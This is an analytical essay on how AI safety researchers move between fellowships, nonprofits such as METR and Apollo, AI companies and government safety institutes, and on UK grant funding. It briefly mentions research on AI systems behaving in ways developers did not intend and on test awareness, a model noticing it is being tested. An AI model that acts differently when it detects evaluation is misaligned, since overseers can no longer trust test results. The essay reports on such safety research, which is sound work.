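
### The careers of 647 fellows

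Someone in the field compiled a broader record from the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes. All nine are late-stage fellowships, which a fellow could plausibly leave straight for a job. MATS accounted for 218 of the fellows, the policy organisation GovAI for 118 and a fellowship called ERA for 84.

Only 80 of the 647, or 12.4%, had done another fellowship beforehand. This suggests that the programmes mostly bring in people from outside the existing fellowship system, as one would expect if the supply of new researchers can grow. It is weaker evidence that those people were new to AI safety, because a doctoral student could have worked on the subject for years without doing a fellowship.

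Another 11.1% did a further fellowship. The compiler found that surprisingly high for programmes meant to lead to jobs. It could mean that there were too few jobs for the people who finished, or that some people need six months of training instead of three. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the data include people who were still on a fellowship and had not had time to start another.

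These repeat fellows make the supply of trainees look larger than it is. Someone who does ERA and then MATS appears in both programmes' totals but can fill only one job. ERA fellows seem particularly likely to go on to another fellowship, as 20.2% of them did, compared with 6.9% of MATS fellows.

The compiler also made quick estimates of how many people later worked in AI safety, using AI tools to extract the information and judging each job subjectively, without a formal definition of AI safety work. The compiler warned that the results were only a rough indication. About 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. That figure is relevant to the size of the field, but it doesn't show whether people chose METR or a government institute.

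These data come from online profiles rather than a questionnaire, so they avoid the usual problem of people choosing not to reply, but they cover only people whose profiles could be found. The 218 MATS alumni included are fewer than half of the total. The data may also undercount those who went into government, since intelligence and security staff are hard to find online.

Like the institutes' staff lists, even a complete list of jobs would not show what the fellows would otherwise have done. The compiler considered this the hardest question about the data and asked readers for ideas on answering it.

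Comparing fellows by citizenship might help show whether the EU AI Office drew staff away from nonprofits, because its citizenship rule kept it from hiring many fellows from outside the EU. If EU citizens became less likely to join nonprofits after the office began hiring in 2024, and other fellows did not, the office would be a plausible cause. The comparison would require data on each fellow's citizenship, and there may be too few EU fellows for a clear result. It would not work for the UK institute, which has no comparable rule for technical posts.

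MATS asked fellows from its winter 2023–24 programme what they would have done without it. It reports that 24% said they might have done independent research without a mentor, 21% might have worked at a technology company outside AI safety, 13% might have done independent research with a mentor, and 13% might have taken classes. Fellows could choose more than one answer.

Those answers suggest that MATS supported some people who would have worked on AI safety anyway and kept others from taking unrelated jobs. However, fellows who liked the programme may have exaggerated how much it changed their plans. An institute could ask its recruits the same kind of question.

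### Many juniors and few supervisors

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and other organisations. They described a field with many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. Mentoring suffers when one senior person takes on too many juniors, so even well-funded organisations cannot grow quickly. Many therefore hire only people who can choose their own research questions and contribute immediately.

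The number of applicants fits this account. In September 2025, Kidd wrote in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* that applications to MATS were growing by 70% a year. The field grew by only about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, which comes from the same unsigned website as the alumni analysis, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and MATS made about 120 offers. Kidd also said in his podcast interview that the planned size of the programme was 120.

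Many of the 2,200 applicants may have had no realistic chance of doing the work. Around 600 reached the final stage, where mentors chose their fellows. That is five people for each place, within the 2023 founder's guess of 2 to 20. However, MATS offers training places, not permanent jobs. Some applicants would also have been unavailable for a full-time job, since 48% of fellows in winter 2023–24 were still studying for a degree.

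It is also hard to tell how many of the 600 were good enough. MATS had narrowed the field using a score that an AI model helped produce from the applications. Among 87 applicants who took a work test designed by Anthropic, the score had almost no correlation with the test results (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). A weak correlation was more likely because the 87 had already passed earlier stages and so had fairly similar scores. But the result is still a reason not to assume that everyone who reached the final stage could do the job.

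When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who could not find a better option. He knows the applicants better than almost anyone outside MATS, but he also has a reason to rate them highly, since a large number of capable people without places is a strong argument for expanding his programme.

MATS's interviews have a similar weakness. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and wrote up its impressions without counting how many people held each view. Most of the interviewees worked in management, and busy managers may be quick to see a shortage of managers. But MATS mainly trains juniors, so its report that employers had trouble absorbing them was less flattering to MATS than it might have been.

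MATS attributed the shortage of supervisors to the field's rapid growth and did not mention government hiring as a cause. That is weak evidence against a large effect, because managers who had recently lost their best people to an institute might well have mentioned it. But some of the interviewees worked for government bodies, and MATS did not say it had asked anyone where their former staff went.

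### What it costs to lose each kind of person

If supervision limits a nonprofit's growth, losing a junior applicant to government may do it very little harm. Suppose METR offers a job to a new graduate who chooses the UK institute instead. The intended supervisor still has time for a new recruit, so METR can make an offer to the next person on its list. METR loses only the difference between its first choice and its second, which should be small when there are many good applicants.

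If the supervisor leaves METR for the institute, METR may also have to turn away juniors. The interviews suggest that few organisations have a supervisor to spare.

Senior people also differ in how hard they are to replace. MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) sorts people in the field into "Connectors", who turn ideas about AI safety into new lines of research; "Iterators", who develop those lines through experiments; and "Amplifiers", who manage people and projects so that a team can grow. In his podcast interview, Kidd described Connectors as rare and almost always already employed, often at an organisation they founded, and gave Paul Christiano as an example. He also said that organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most, and that many of MATS's own research managers were Amplifiers.

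This makes the confirmed direct moves look more serious. When Christiano left the Alignment Research Center for the US institute, the center lost the kind of person employers can hardly ever recruit. Cameron Holmes was a senior research manager at MATS before he moved to the UK institute, so he was probably an Amplifier. Two moves are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show that governments have taken people whom nonprofits would struggle to replace.

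Even with many applicants, nonprofits may also find juniors hard to replace. The employers MATS interviewed trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a researcher they knew, far more than qualifications or interviews. Only some applicants have such a recommendation. If the institute hires one of them, the next person on METR's list may be just as able, but METR may have no good way to find out and may leave the post empty. Several employers asked for better references from fellowships, which would reduce this problem.

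Employers also told MATS that a three-month project was often too short to show whether someone could work independently. A nonprofit therefore cannot know which of its junior applicants would have become team leaders. Most of the juniors it loses to an institute will make little difference to it, but a few would have gone on to run its most important research. The effect of losing those few would appear only years later, and probably nobody would connect it with an offer that a graduate turned down in 2024.

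AI could make senior people more valuable. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. They thought experienced engineers already benefited more from AI tools because they could recognize badly designed AI-written code. If the interviewees are right, losing senior staff will hurt nonprofits more than it does now, while losing junior staff will hurt them less. Nonprofits will also have fewer junior jobs in which to train future team leaders, so a senior researcher who leaves for government in 2027 could be harder to replace than one who left in 2023.

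## What people who moved and people who hire say

A few senior researchers have publicly explained why they changed jobs, and they mostly name AI companies as the employers they left or turned down. The institutes were probably competing for these people mainly with companies rather than nonprofits. But most of these researchers were recruiting when they wrote, which gave them a reason to mention the famous companies their colleagues had given up.

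### Why Irving joined the UK institute

Geoffrey Irving has given the fullest account. He left Google DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the UK institute in April 2024. In his 2024 essay, he compared the institute with one alternative, a technical safety team at an AI company.

He argued first that every existing safety method still had important problems to solve before anyone could rely on it, and that AI was improving faster than the methods were. He thought governments could help society act more cautiously if they understood the risks. He also expected to do more good in technical work close to policy, because it was even shorter of people, especially senior people, than the rest of AI safety. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He had also felt uneasy at the companies, because safety work there can speed up AI progress.

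Irving did not mention METR, Apollo or any other nonprofit as an option. He may never have seriously considered one. But he was writing for people thinking about a similar move, and if most of them worked at companies, a comparison with nonprofits would not have helped them much.

In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that in 2023 he had thought of the move as giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He had come to believe that the most important research was the kind that needs full access to the inner workings of the newest models, or enough computing power to train them at full scale, and is easiest to do inside a company. "This was a bad take!" he wrote, and he put it down partly to groupthink at the companies.

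Irving wrote this when he was about to start a nonprofit, so he had a reason to praise independent research. But he had named the same alternative in 2024, well before he announced the plan, so his account of what he would otherwise have done is fairly convincing.

His second choice in 2023 therefore depended on a belief he has since dropped. If other company researchers have dropped it too, the institutes and the nonprofits will compete for them more directly than they did when the institutes opened.

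Irving also said that some of the institute's work matters because the institute is part of the government. In his first few days there, for example, officials asked him to check the technical wording of commitments that AI companies were about to make at a summit in Seoul. He said other work is good simply because the institute is an independent research organisation with talented staff. A nonprofit could do much of this work, so people who join the institute to do it are more likely to be people a nonprofit could have hired.

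### Why he left, and whom he took with him

Irving left for family reasons. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that it was better for his partner to be back in the United States, and that London and the San Francisco area were the two places where he could do his work. His departure is therefore little evidence that the institute had become less attractive than a nonprofit. He planned to stay on as an adviser, and his essay announcing the move sought senior researchers who might take over his job.

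His new nonprofit, Resolution, launched under the name Sequent. It works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Two of the other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, also came from the UK institute, and more researchers from the institute's alignment team are joining. The remaining founders came from Timaeus, an existing alignment research group.

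Pfau is one of the ten research staff in the earlier table, where he counts as a recruit from a university. If the institute diverted him from a nonprofit, it did so for only a few years, and the nonprofit that eventually hired him also gained his experience at the institute. His case is a reason to follow recruits for several years before counting them as lost to nonprofits.

Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Even with 40 staff, it would be larger than METR is now. The founders plan to hire experienced researchers and, for now, nobody who needs substantial mentoring. They acknowledge that the field is short of experienced people to found new organisations, and that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting those same people.

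This is an unusually frank admission from an employer, and it is credible because it runs against the founders' interests. If Resolution meets its target mainly by hiring from other nonprofits, it could easily take more of their experienced staff than the UK institute is known to have taken. The founders hope that close ties with other alignment groups will limit the damage.

### Where Irving thinks safety researchers should work

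In the same interview, Irving said that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments or nonprofits. He argued that a company already has many safety researchers, so when one leaves, the others can take over part of the work, while the same person would add more to an organisation that has few. He added that it would probably be bad if all of them left for government at once.

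He was comparing companies with everyone else, and did not discuss whether someone at METR should move to the UK institute. His argument gives some reason against such a move. METR is much smaller than the institute, so it would have fewer people to cover for someone who left, and the institute would need the newcomer less. The answer could still differ for a researcher whose skills were especially useful to ministers.

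Irving also said the institute helps nonprofits reach governments, which sometimes listen only to other governments. When the institute presented its own research alongside work by METR or Apollo, he said, governments paid more attention than they would have to the nonprofits alone. If he is right, a researcher who leaves Apollo for the institute might help Apollo's findings reach officials who would otherwise ignore them. But Irving was describing his former employer, and neither METR nor Apollo seems to have said publicly how much this helped.

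He admitted that the institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones. He said this to encourage senior researchers to apply, but employers seldom gain from saying they struggle to fill posts. His account also fits the earlier table, in which half of the ten research staff came from universities. If most recruits are junior, the institute probably affects nonprofits more by hiring people who would otherwise have joined them than by taking their existing staff.

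### Staff who could work at AI companies

A team leader at the UK institute made a related claim in a job advert, which offered "great incentives working in the public interest". When a reader asked for the arguments behind this, the team leader replied that staff cannot have significant conflicts of interest, and that more senior staff are more likely to be people who could work at a frontier lab but have chosen not to. The team leader's argument was that staff therefore have little need to impress the companies whose models they test, although some junior staff may hope to work for those companies later.

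This is only weak evidence about what senior staff would otherwise have done. Someone who could get a job at OpenAI might refuse on principle to work there, which would make a nonprofit the more realistic alternative. The team leader was also defending the institute's independence and had no reason to consider whether the same people might have joined METR.

The remark about junior staff is more relevant to whether the institute drew people away from nonprofits. Without the institute, a graduate who sees it as a step towards a job at Anthropic would probably have looked for another step. That might have been a job at METR, but it might also have been a doctorate or a junior post at a company.

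### A researcher who chose METR

Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR, a nonprofit, the opposite of Irving's choice in 2024. In a September post quoted by DNA India (2026), he wrote that he had left DeepMind's safety team three weeks earlier. He had enjoyed his work there and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and some friends and family found his decision strange. He said he moved because of the danger he saw in AI systems that could help build more capable versions of themselves. At METR he plans to study how AI systems come to behave in ways their developers did not intend, and whether existing safety measures work.

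Engels is one of the few people in the field who have named offers they turned down. All the employers he mentioned are companies, though he may also have considered a government institute without mentioning it. It is unclear whether the two offers were still open when he chose METR, because DNA India wrote that he had "previously" turned them down.

Engels's move strengthened METR without adding anyone to AI safety, since he already worked on it full-time. It also shows that METR can win a researcher away from three of the richest AI companies, so it can presumably compete with the UK institute for some people too. METR's high salaries may have helped, though he did not mention pay as a reason.

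### The argument over who used up the field's talent

In early 2026, people in the field argued publicly about which employers had taken most of its talent. The argument began in a discussion of Anthropic dropping its promise to pause development under certain conditions. One participant thought about 60% of the field's talent and money had gone into plans built on such promises. The estimate included the evaluation groups, especially METR and Apollo, and people working on these promises inside companies and governments.

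That estimate of 60% looks high. METR, Apollo and the three main government institutes together had about 185 people in the 2025 count, or roughly 17% of the field's estimated 1,100. The estimate could be right only if the total should also include a great many company staff, or if funding was much more concentrated than staff. Another participant objected that most people in AI safety do not work on evaluations or promises of this kind, and that interest in evaluations had begun earlier.

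One of METR's leaders replied that METR had not used up much of the field's talent. Only two or three of its current staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. The leader said they tracked this when hiring because they did not want to pull people away from other good work.

A critic disagreed and named 14 METR staff, including the leader, as people with long ties to AI safety. The critic recognised about half the staff list as having been around the field for four to eight years, and thought the 14 would probably be working on a related project if METR did not exist.

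The leader went through the 14 names one by one and rejected nine. Three had not done technical work. Three others had never held a full-time AI safety job, including one whom METR hired partway through a doctorate. Another came straight from an undergraduate degree. METR's president, Chris Painter, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, but mainly as a part-time contractor. The leader was fairly sure that the ninth person's earlier job, deciding on grants, had been far from full-time.

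The leader accepted three of the remaining five people, thought it reasonable to count a fourth, and was unsure about the fifth. They also added someone the critic had missed, whom they called the clearest example. By this count, four to six of METR's staff, rather than two or three, had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. The leader admitted that an earlier wording of the claim was overstated, but still thought METR had not done much harm to the supply of technical staff.

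### Who counts as already in the field

The leader and the critic disagreed more about who counts as already working in AI safety than about the facts of anyone's career. The leader counted people who had held a full-time technical job, while the critic also counted interns, students, grantmakers and organisers. This choice also affects any estimate of how many people the UK institute drew from the field. The table applies both standards to METR and to the ten institute researchers identified earlier.

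| Standard | METR, about 35 staff | UK institute, ten identified researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier full-time technical safety job | 4 to 6 | 1 |
| Any substantial earlier tie to AI safety | at least 15 | at least 5 |

Only one institute researcher, Joseph Bloom, clearly meets the narrower standard. Benjamin Hilton and Cameron Holmes came from nonprofits but did not do technical safety research there. Pfau was a doctoral student working on AI safety, and Alexandra Souly had been an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so the critic would probably count both. In this small and unrepresentative sample, either almost none of the institute's recruits came from the field or at least half did, depending on the standard.

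The broader standard is better for finding new entrants who were diverted from other safety employers. A student who has spent two years on AI safety projects will very likely look for a job in the field, so whoever hires them is probably taking them from one of those employers. The narrower standard is better for judging the loss of experienced staff.

A career history can also make it seem that someone had more job options than they did. The METR leader said that more than one of the 14 had unusually few other options when METR hired them, for personal reasons similar to poor health or being tied to one place. The leader was defending METR and did not say who they were. But an employer may well know things like this about its recruits that a critic reading their profiles usually would not. The UK institute could likewise have hired people in London who couldn't move to Berkeley.

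The critic's side also objected that technical skill may not be the scarcest talent. Two participants thought that people who could organise, start organisations or explain the risks to the public were at least as valuable. If so, a nonprofit could suffer badly by losing an able manager to government even if it kept all its researchers. But the UK institute seems to have hired many of its managers from the civil service, where nonprofits were probably not recruiting.

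### The companies' share

The METR leader thought Anthropic had drawn on the field's experienced technical staff far more than METR had, and listed 30 of Anthropic's people from memory. The leader said all 30 had years of experience in technical AI safety, but expected to be wrong about two or so. The leader counted 21 from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and nine who had worked full-time on safety at universities or nonprofits. One of the nine, Collin Burns, who briefly directed the US centre, had in fact come to Anthropic from OpenAI, which leaves eight from universities or nonprofits.

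So most of the people on the list moved from one company to another, which took no staff from nonprofits. Still, eight is well above the number of experienced technical researchers known to have left nonprofits for the UK institute. The comparison is biased in the institute's favour, because the leader knew many of Anthropic's staff and the institute keeps most of its researchers' names private.

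Another participant agreed that METR had done no significant harm, but said Anthropic had done massive harm to the supply of safety researchers available to other employers. They thought Google DeepMind's safety team had done moderate harm, partly offset because many people prefer to live in London. Someone who won't leave London was unlikely to join METR in Berkeley anyway, and the same reasoning would reduce the harm that the UK institute does to METR. It would not reduce the harm to Apollo, which is also in London.

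"Harm" here means fewer people available to other employers. Anthropic's safety researchers still work on AI safety, so the field may not have shrunk when some of them left universities or nonprofits. Someone who wants independent checks on AI companies would still regret those moves, and would probably prefer that the researchers had gone to a government institute.

The critic who thought too much talent had gone into evaluations accepted that METR had taken less than Anthropic or OpenAI, but ranked METR and Apollo next after the companies. The METR leader asked whether the UK institute wasn't much larger than either group. It was larger than both combined in the 2025 count, but its size alone doesn't show where its staff came from.

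### Complaints that nobody has made

No one who left a nonprofit for a government institute appears to have publicly explained why. Hilton and Holmes list their jobs but give no reasons for moving. An account from either of them would be more useful than Irving's for judging the effect on nonprofits, because Irving came from a company.

No nonprofit leader appears to have complained publicly about losing staff to a government institute. METR's complaint about recruiting, as Business Standard reported it, is about the supply of evaluators and does not single out another employer.

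The silence could have other causes. METR and Apollo work with the UK institute, and a leader might not want to criticise a partner. Some may be glad to see a former colleague advising ministers. But METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to test the company's models, and one of METR's leaders still named 30 of Anthropic's staff in a public argument about who had taken the field's talent. If the UK institute had hired several people from METR, that argument would have been a natural place to mention it, but the leader brought up only the institute's size.

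Apollo was probably more likely than METR to lose staff to the institute, because it is in the same city. An opponent of evaluation work who advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has described three people leaving Apollo, all for companies. Two of its co-founders went to Goodfire, the interpretability company, and another employee went to Google DeepMind. But the writer was arguing that evaluators are too close to the AI industry, and counted the UK institute as an evaluator alongside METR and Apollo, so the writer would have had little reason to mention an Apollo researcher who left for the institute.

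## People and money that flow back to outside groups

A count of researchers who left nonprofits for government institutes leaves out those who returned a few years later and any work the institutes paid nonprofits to do. About as many people are known to have returned as to have left, although nobody appears to have gone from an institute to METR, Apollo or Redwood. Government money has probably helped nonprofits less than returning staff have, because most of the known grants went to universities.

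### Where people went next

The table lists eight people who left the UK institute or the US centre, grouped by their next main job. It does not include everyone who left.

| Next main job | Left the UK institute | Left the US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Irving, Holness-Tofts and Pfau (Resolution), Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence) | Christiano (ARC) |
| Company | — | Kelly (Anthropic) |
| University | Krueger | — |
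| Government | Beaumont (GCHQ) | — |

Five of the eight went to nonprofits. Hilton and Holmes probably moved directly from nonprofits to the UK institute, and Christiano to the US one. Leaving out Chowdhury, who apparently kept her nonprofit job throughout, nonprofits lost three people to the institutes and gained four.

Three of the four joined Irving's new nonprofit, so most of the gain comes from a single decision to start an organisation. Neither that nonprofit nor ARC is an evaluator, so evaluation nonprofits have got almost nobody back. Hilton and Holmes have not returned to their former employers either.

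Irving and Pfau had not come to the institute from nonprofits, so institutes can also supply nonprofits with people they might never have hired directly.

The table probably leaves out many people who went to companies. Nonprofit founders announce new hires because they want donors and applicants to know, but an engineer who leaves the UK institute for OpenAI may only update an online profile. Kelly's move is known because she directed the US institute. METR would probably not have tried to hire her, since she was an economic policy adviser.

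Neither government appears to have published how many institute staff leave each year. Even a modest rate could matter to nonprofits such as METR, which has only about 35 staff. As a hypothetical example, if a fifth of the UK institute's roughly 100 technical staff left each year and a quarter of those joined nonprofits, nonprofits would gain about five experienced people a year.

The size of the loss also depends on how long people stay. ARC, for example, lost about two years of Christiano's work rather than the rest of his career. If most recruits from nonprofits also returned after a similar time, the losses would be mostly temporary. But two years is a long time in this field, and a nonprofit that needed an experienced evaluator in 2024 could not wait until 2026.

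### The American dismissals of 2025

In February 2025, the US government appeared about to dismiss nearly all of its AI safety institute's staff at once. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that every probationary employee at NIST, the institute's parent agency, expected to be fired, leaving the institute "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number at up to about 500. Some employees had already received verbal notice, but officials had not decided how large the cuts would be. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees, according to Fortune (2025).

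Nearly all of the institute's staff were on probation, so the plan to dismiss probationary staff would have been a useful test of whether the institute had drawn people away from nonprofits. If those dismissed had gone to METR or Redwood, that would have shown that the government had been employing people nonprofits could use. If they had all gone to companies, nonprofits had probably lost little when the institute hired them, though some doubt would have remained because METR might have made offers to people who then chose a company.

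The dismissals turned out to be much smaller. On 3 March NIST fired 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices that run the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American semiconductor production. None of the 73 were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals and noted that the Act had let NIST hire scientists and engineers. Some of the 42 may therefore have had technical training, but their offices dealt with chips, not AI safety.

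That leaves at most 31 people who could have worked at the institute. The number who did is not public. Hyperdimensional reported that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition", which fits Axios's statement that no technical staff lost their jobs. The institute therefore let go few or no evaluators METR could have hired, so the dismissals provide almost no evidence about whether it had been keeping such people from nonprofits.

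In February, Lawfare reported that NIST planned 497 layoffs and repeated the warning that they might gut the institute. NIST fired about 15% of that number in March. Because the government mostly did not carry out the plan, the February articles are not good evidence that the cuts sent many evaluators to nonprofits or companies.

Some staff may have resigned anyway. People who had spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs had good reason to look for others, and Axios expected dismissed science and technology staff to find plenty of demand in the private sector. The 2025 count of the field listed ten technical staff at the US centre that September, but no comparable count exists from before the cuts, so it is unclear whether the number had fallen.

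### Partners who may not have been paid

The UK taskforce had 11 partners, according to a list from OpenMined, one of the last to join in 2023. Seven were nonprofits at the time: ARC Evals (now METR), Apollo, Redwood, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, the research organisation RAND, and OpenMined, which builds open-source software for AI governance. The other four, Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific and Trail of Bits, were companies.

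There appears to be no public record of whether the taskforce paid the three evaluation and control groups, or how much. A paid contract lets a small organisation hire someone to do the work, while unpaid work takes up time its existing staff would have spent on something else. ARC Evals agreed to help the taskforce assess risks from the next generation of models before the summit in November 2023. If the taskforce did not pay for this help, it used some of ARC Evals' staff time without hiring anyone.

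Any payments METR received from the British government were probably small compared with its philanthropic grants. Apollo may have depended more on such payments, since it was only a few months old when it became a partner.

Donors sometimes pay for work that nonprofits do for governments. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, described a grant to FAR.AI for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. FAR.AI was developing the tests for a consortium that works for the EU AI Office. Another grant, of $200,000, went to Apart Research for a six-month project to run similar tests before the office gained new enforcement powers in August. Both grants supported the office's work, though the office may also pay consortium members itself.

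The UK's AI Security Institute has also paid outsiders for individual pieces of work. It says that in November 2024 it offered bounties for new tests of dangerous abilities and for agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in steps. Bounties let people who know how to build tests help the government without leaving their employer.

### Grants that went mostly to universities

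The UK institute did not deliver its first grant programme until April 2025, almost two years after the taskforce began hiring. A nonprofit that lost a staff member in 2023 could not have used a grant from the institute to replace them that year or the next.

The programme gave up to £200,000 each to 20 projects on systemic safety, meaning how to protect institutions and infrastructure that use AI. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the recipients, and 17 of the projects involve a university. The other three grants went to Newton's Tree, a health technology firm; a government safety laboratory working with a partner called Emlyn Square; and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

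The Turing Institute is legally a charity, but it has little in common with METR or Apollo, and its project was about disinformation during security incidents. So one grant in 20 went to a nonprofit outside a university, and none went to an evaluation nonprofit. Nonprofits could apply, but it is not known how many of the more than 300 applications came from groups like METR. A team at Oxford did receive a grant for a project similar to those groups' work, developing ways to test AI agents that operate a computer.

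A second programme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. A university can easily pay salaries for a few months while it waits, but a new nonprofit with small reserves might not be able to.

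The Alignment Project is much larger. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and in February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced 60 grants and total funding of £27 million. When the project launched, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, which had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The fund could have changed nonprofits' finances considerably if it had given them most of its money.

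The February announcement did not break down the total by nonprofits, universities and firms. It described three of the 60 projects, and recipients' news pages describe at least four more. None of these seven is at an evaluation nonprofit. One belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design. Five belong to academics at universities such as Stanford, Yale and MIT, including two described in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The seventh is at an academic research institute, the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany.

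Seven projects are too few to say much about the other 53, and the sample probably leans towards universities, which publicise their staff's awards more than small nonprofits do. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, is one of the fund's expert advisers, which takes up some of his time whether or not Redwood receives any money.

Governments provided only part of the £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Some of the philanthropic backers might otherwise have given money directly to nonprofits. If so, the fund moved donations from nonprofits to universities, and its total overstates what the government gave back.

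The money may also not be steady. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute planned a second funding round for that summer. By August the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026 and mentioned only further "academic grant programs".

### How many researcher-years the money could buy

A researcher-year is one person working full-time for a year. Estimating how many the Alignment Project funded at nonprofits requires assuming what share of the money they received and how much a researcher costs them per year.

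The table uses three values for nonprofits' share. The lowest, 5%, matches the systemic safety grants, where nonprofits got one grant in 20. The middle value, 15%, is close to the one project in seven in the sample above. The highest, 30%, is close to two in seven, the result if the ELLIS Institute also counts as a nonprofit. All three values assume that nonprofits' grants were of average size.

The lower cost, £150,000 a year, might be realistic for a London nonprofit. It covers a salary of £110,000, the middle of the UK institute's range in late 2023, plus £40,000 for taxes, an office and equipment. The higher cost, £370,000, is roughly the $500,000 assumed earlier for METR, converted at the exchange rate implied by the pound figure for OpenAI's contribution and the $7.5 million that OpenAI reported.

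| Nonprofits' share of £27 million | Money | Researcher-years at £150,000 | Researcher-years at £370,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £1.35 million | 9 | 4 |
| 15% | £4.05 million | 27 | 11 |
| 30% | £8.1 million | 54 | 22 |

In the middle case, nonprofits could employ 13 or 14 people for two years at London costs, but only five or six at METR's costs. The UK institute's technical staff work at least 200 researcher-years in the same time.

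These figures are probably too high, because grants also pay for things other than staff. The fund can give computing credits as well as cash, and DIGIT reported at the launch that up to £5 million was available in credits. If the £27 million includes those credits, £22 million is left for everything else, and the estimate of 27 researcher-years falls to 22.

The same money pays for more research time at universities. The grant to the ELLIS Institute (2026) funds five full-time researchers for two years, or ten researcher-years. No grant in the round was larger than £1 million, so each researcher-year cost the fund at most £100,000. At that price, £4.05 million would buy 40 researcher-years rather than 27. An institute that wants the most research for its money therefore has a reason to prefer universities, even if it has no objection to nonprofits.

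### Whether money helps a group that is short of people

METR says it is short of people, not money, so a grant would do little for it. Grants to other groups could even worsen the shortage. If the number of experienced researchers is fixed for now, each one that LawZero or a university hires with a grant leaves one fewer for METR. Goolsbee found this effect when research money turned into higher pay.

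Government grants can also draw new researchers away from outside groups, even when the government hires no one. The ELLIS team studies test awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. METR or Apollo might have liked to hire a young researcher who instead spends two years on this work with British funding. When the grant ends, that researcher will have the skills evaluators need and may apply to work for one of them. The grant therefore probably hurts evaluators for the first two years and helps them afterwards, unless AI companies hire most of the team.

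The case for the grants is stronger where they reach people who were never going to work for a nonprofit. One grant pays for work by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. Another went to Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE) and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). Professors like these were very unlikely to resign to join METR, so any time they now spend on alignment is a net addition to the field, though for most of them it is probably a small part of the week.

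Unlike METR, some groups evidently have people and a plan and lack only money. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, and its staff thought 101 were good enough to develop into full proposals. It funded 60 of those and turned down the other 41. Irving's new nonprofit is also still looking for money.

The UK institute's software may be worth more to METR than the institute's grants. In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, its framework for testing language models, free for anyone to use, and that November it added dozens of ready-made evaluations. A group that adopts them needs fewer engineers to build the same tools, though it still needs people who can design new tests and interpret the results.
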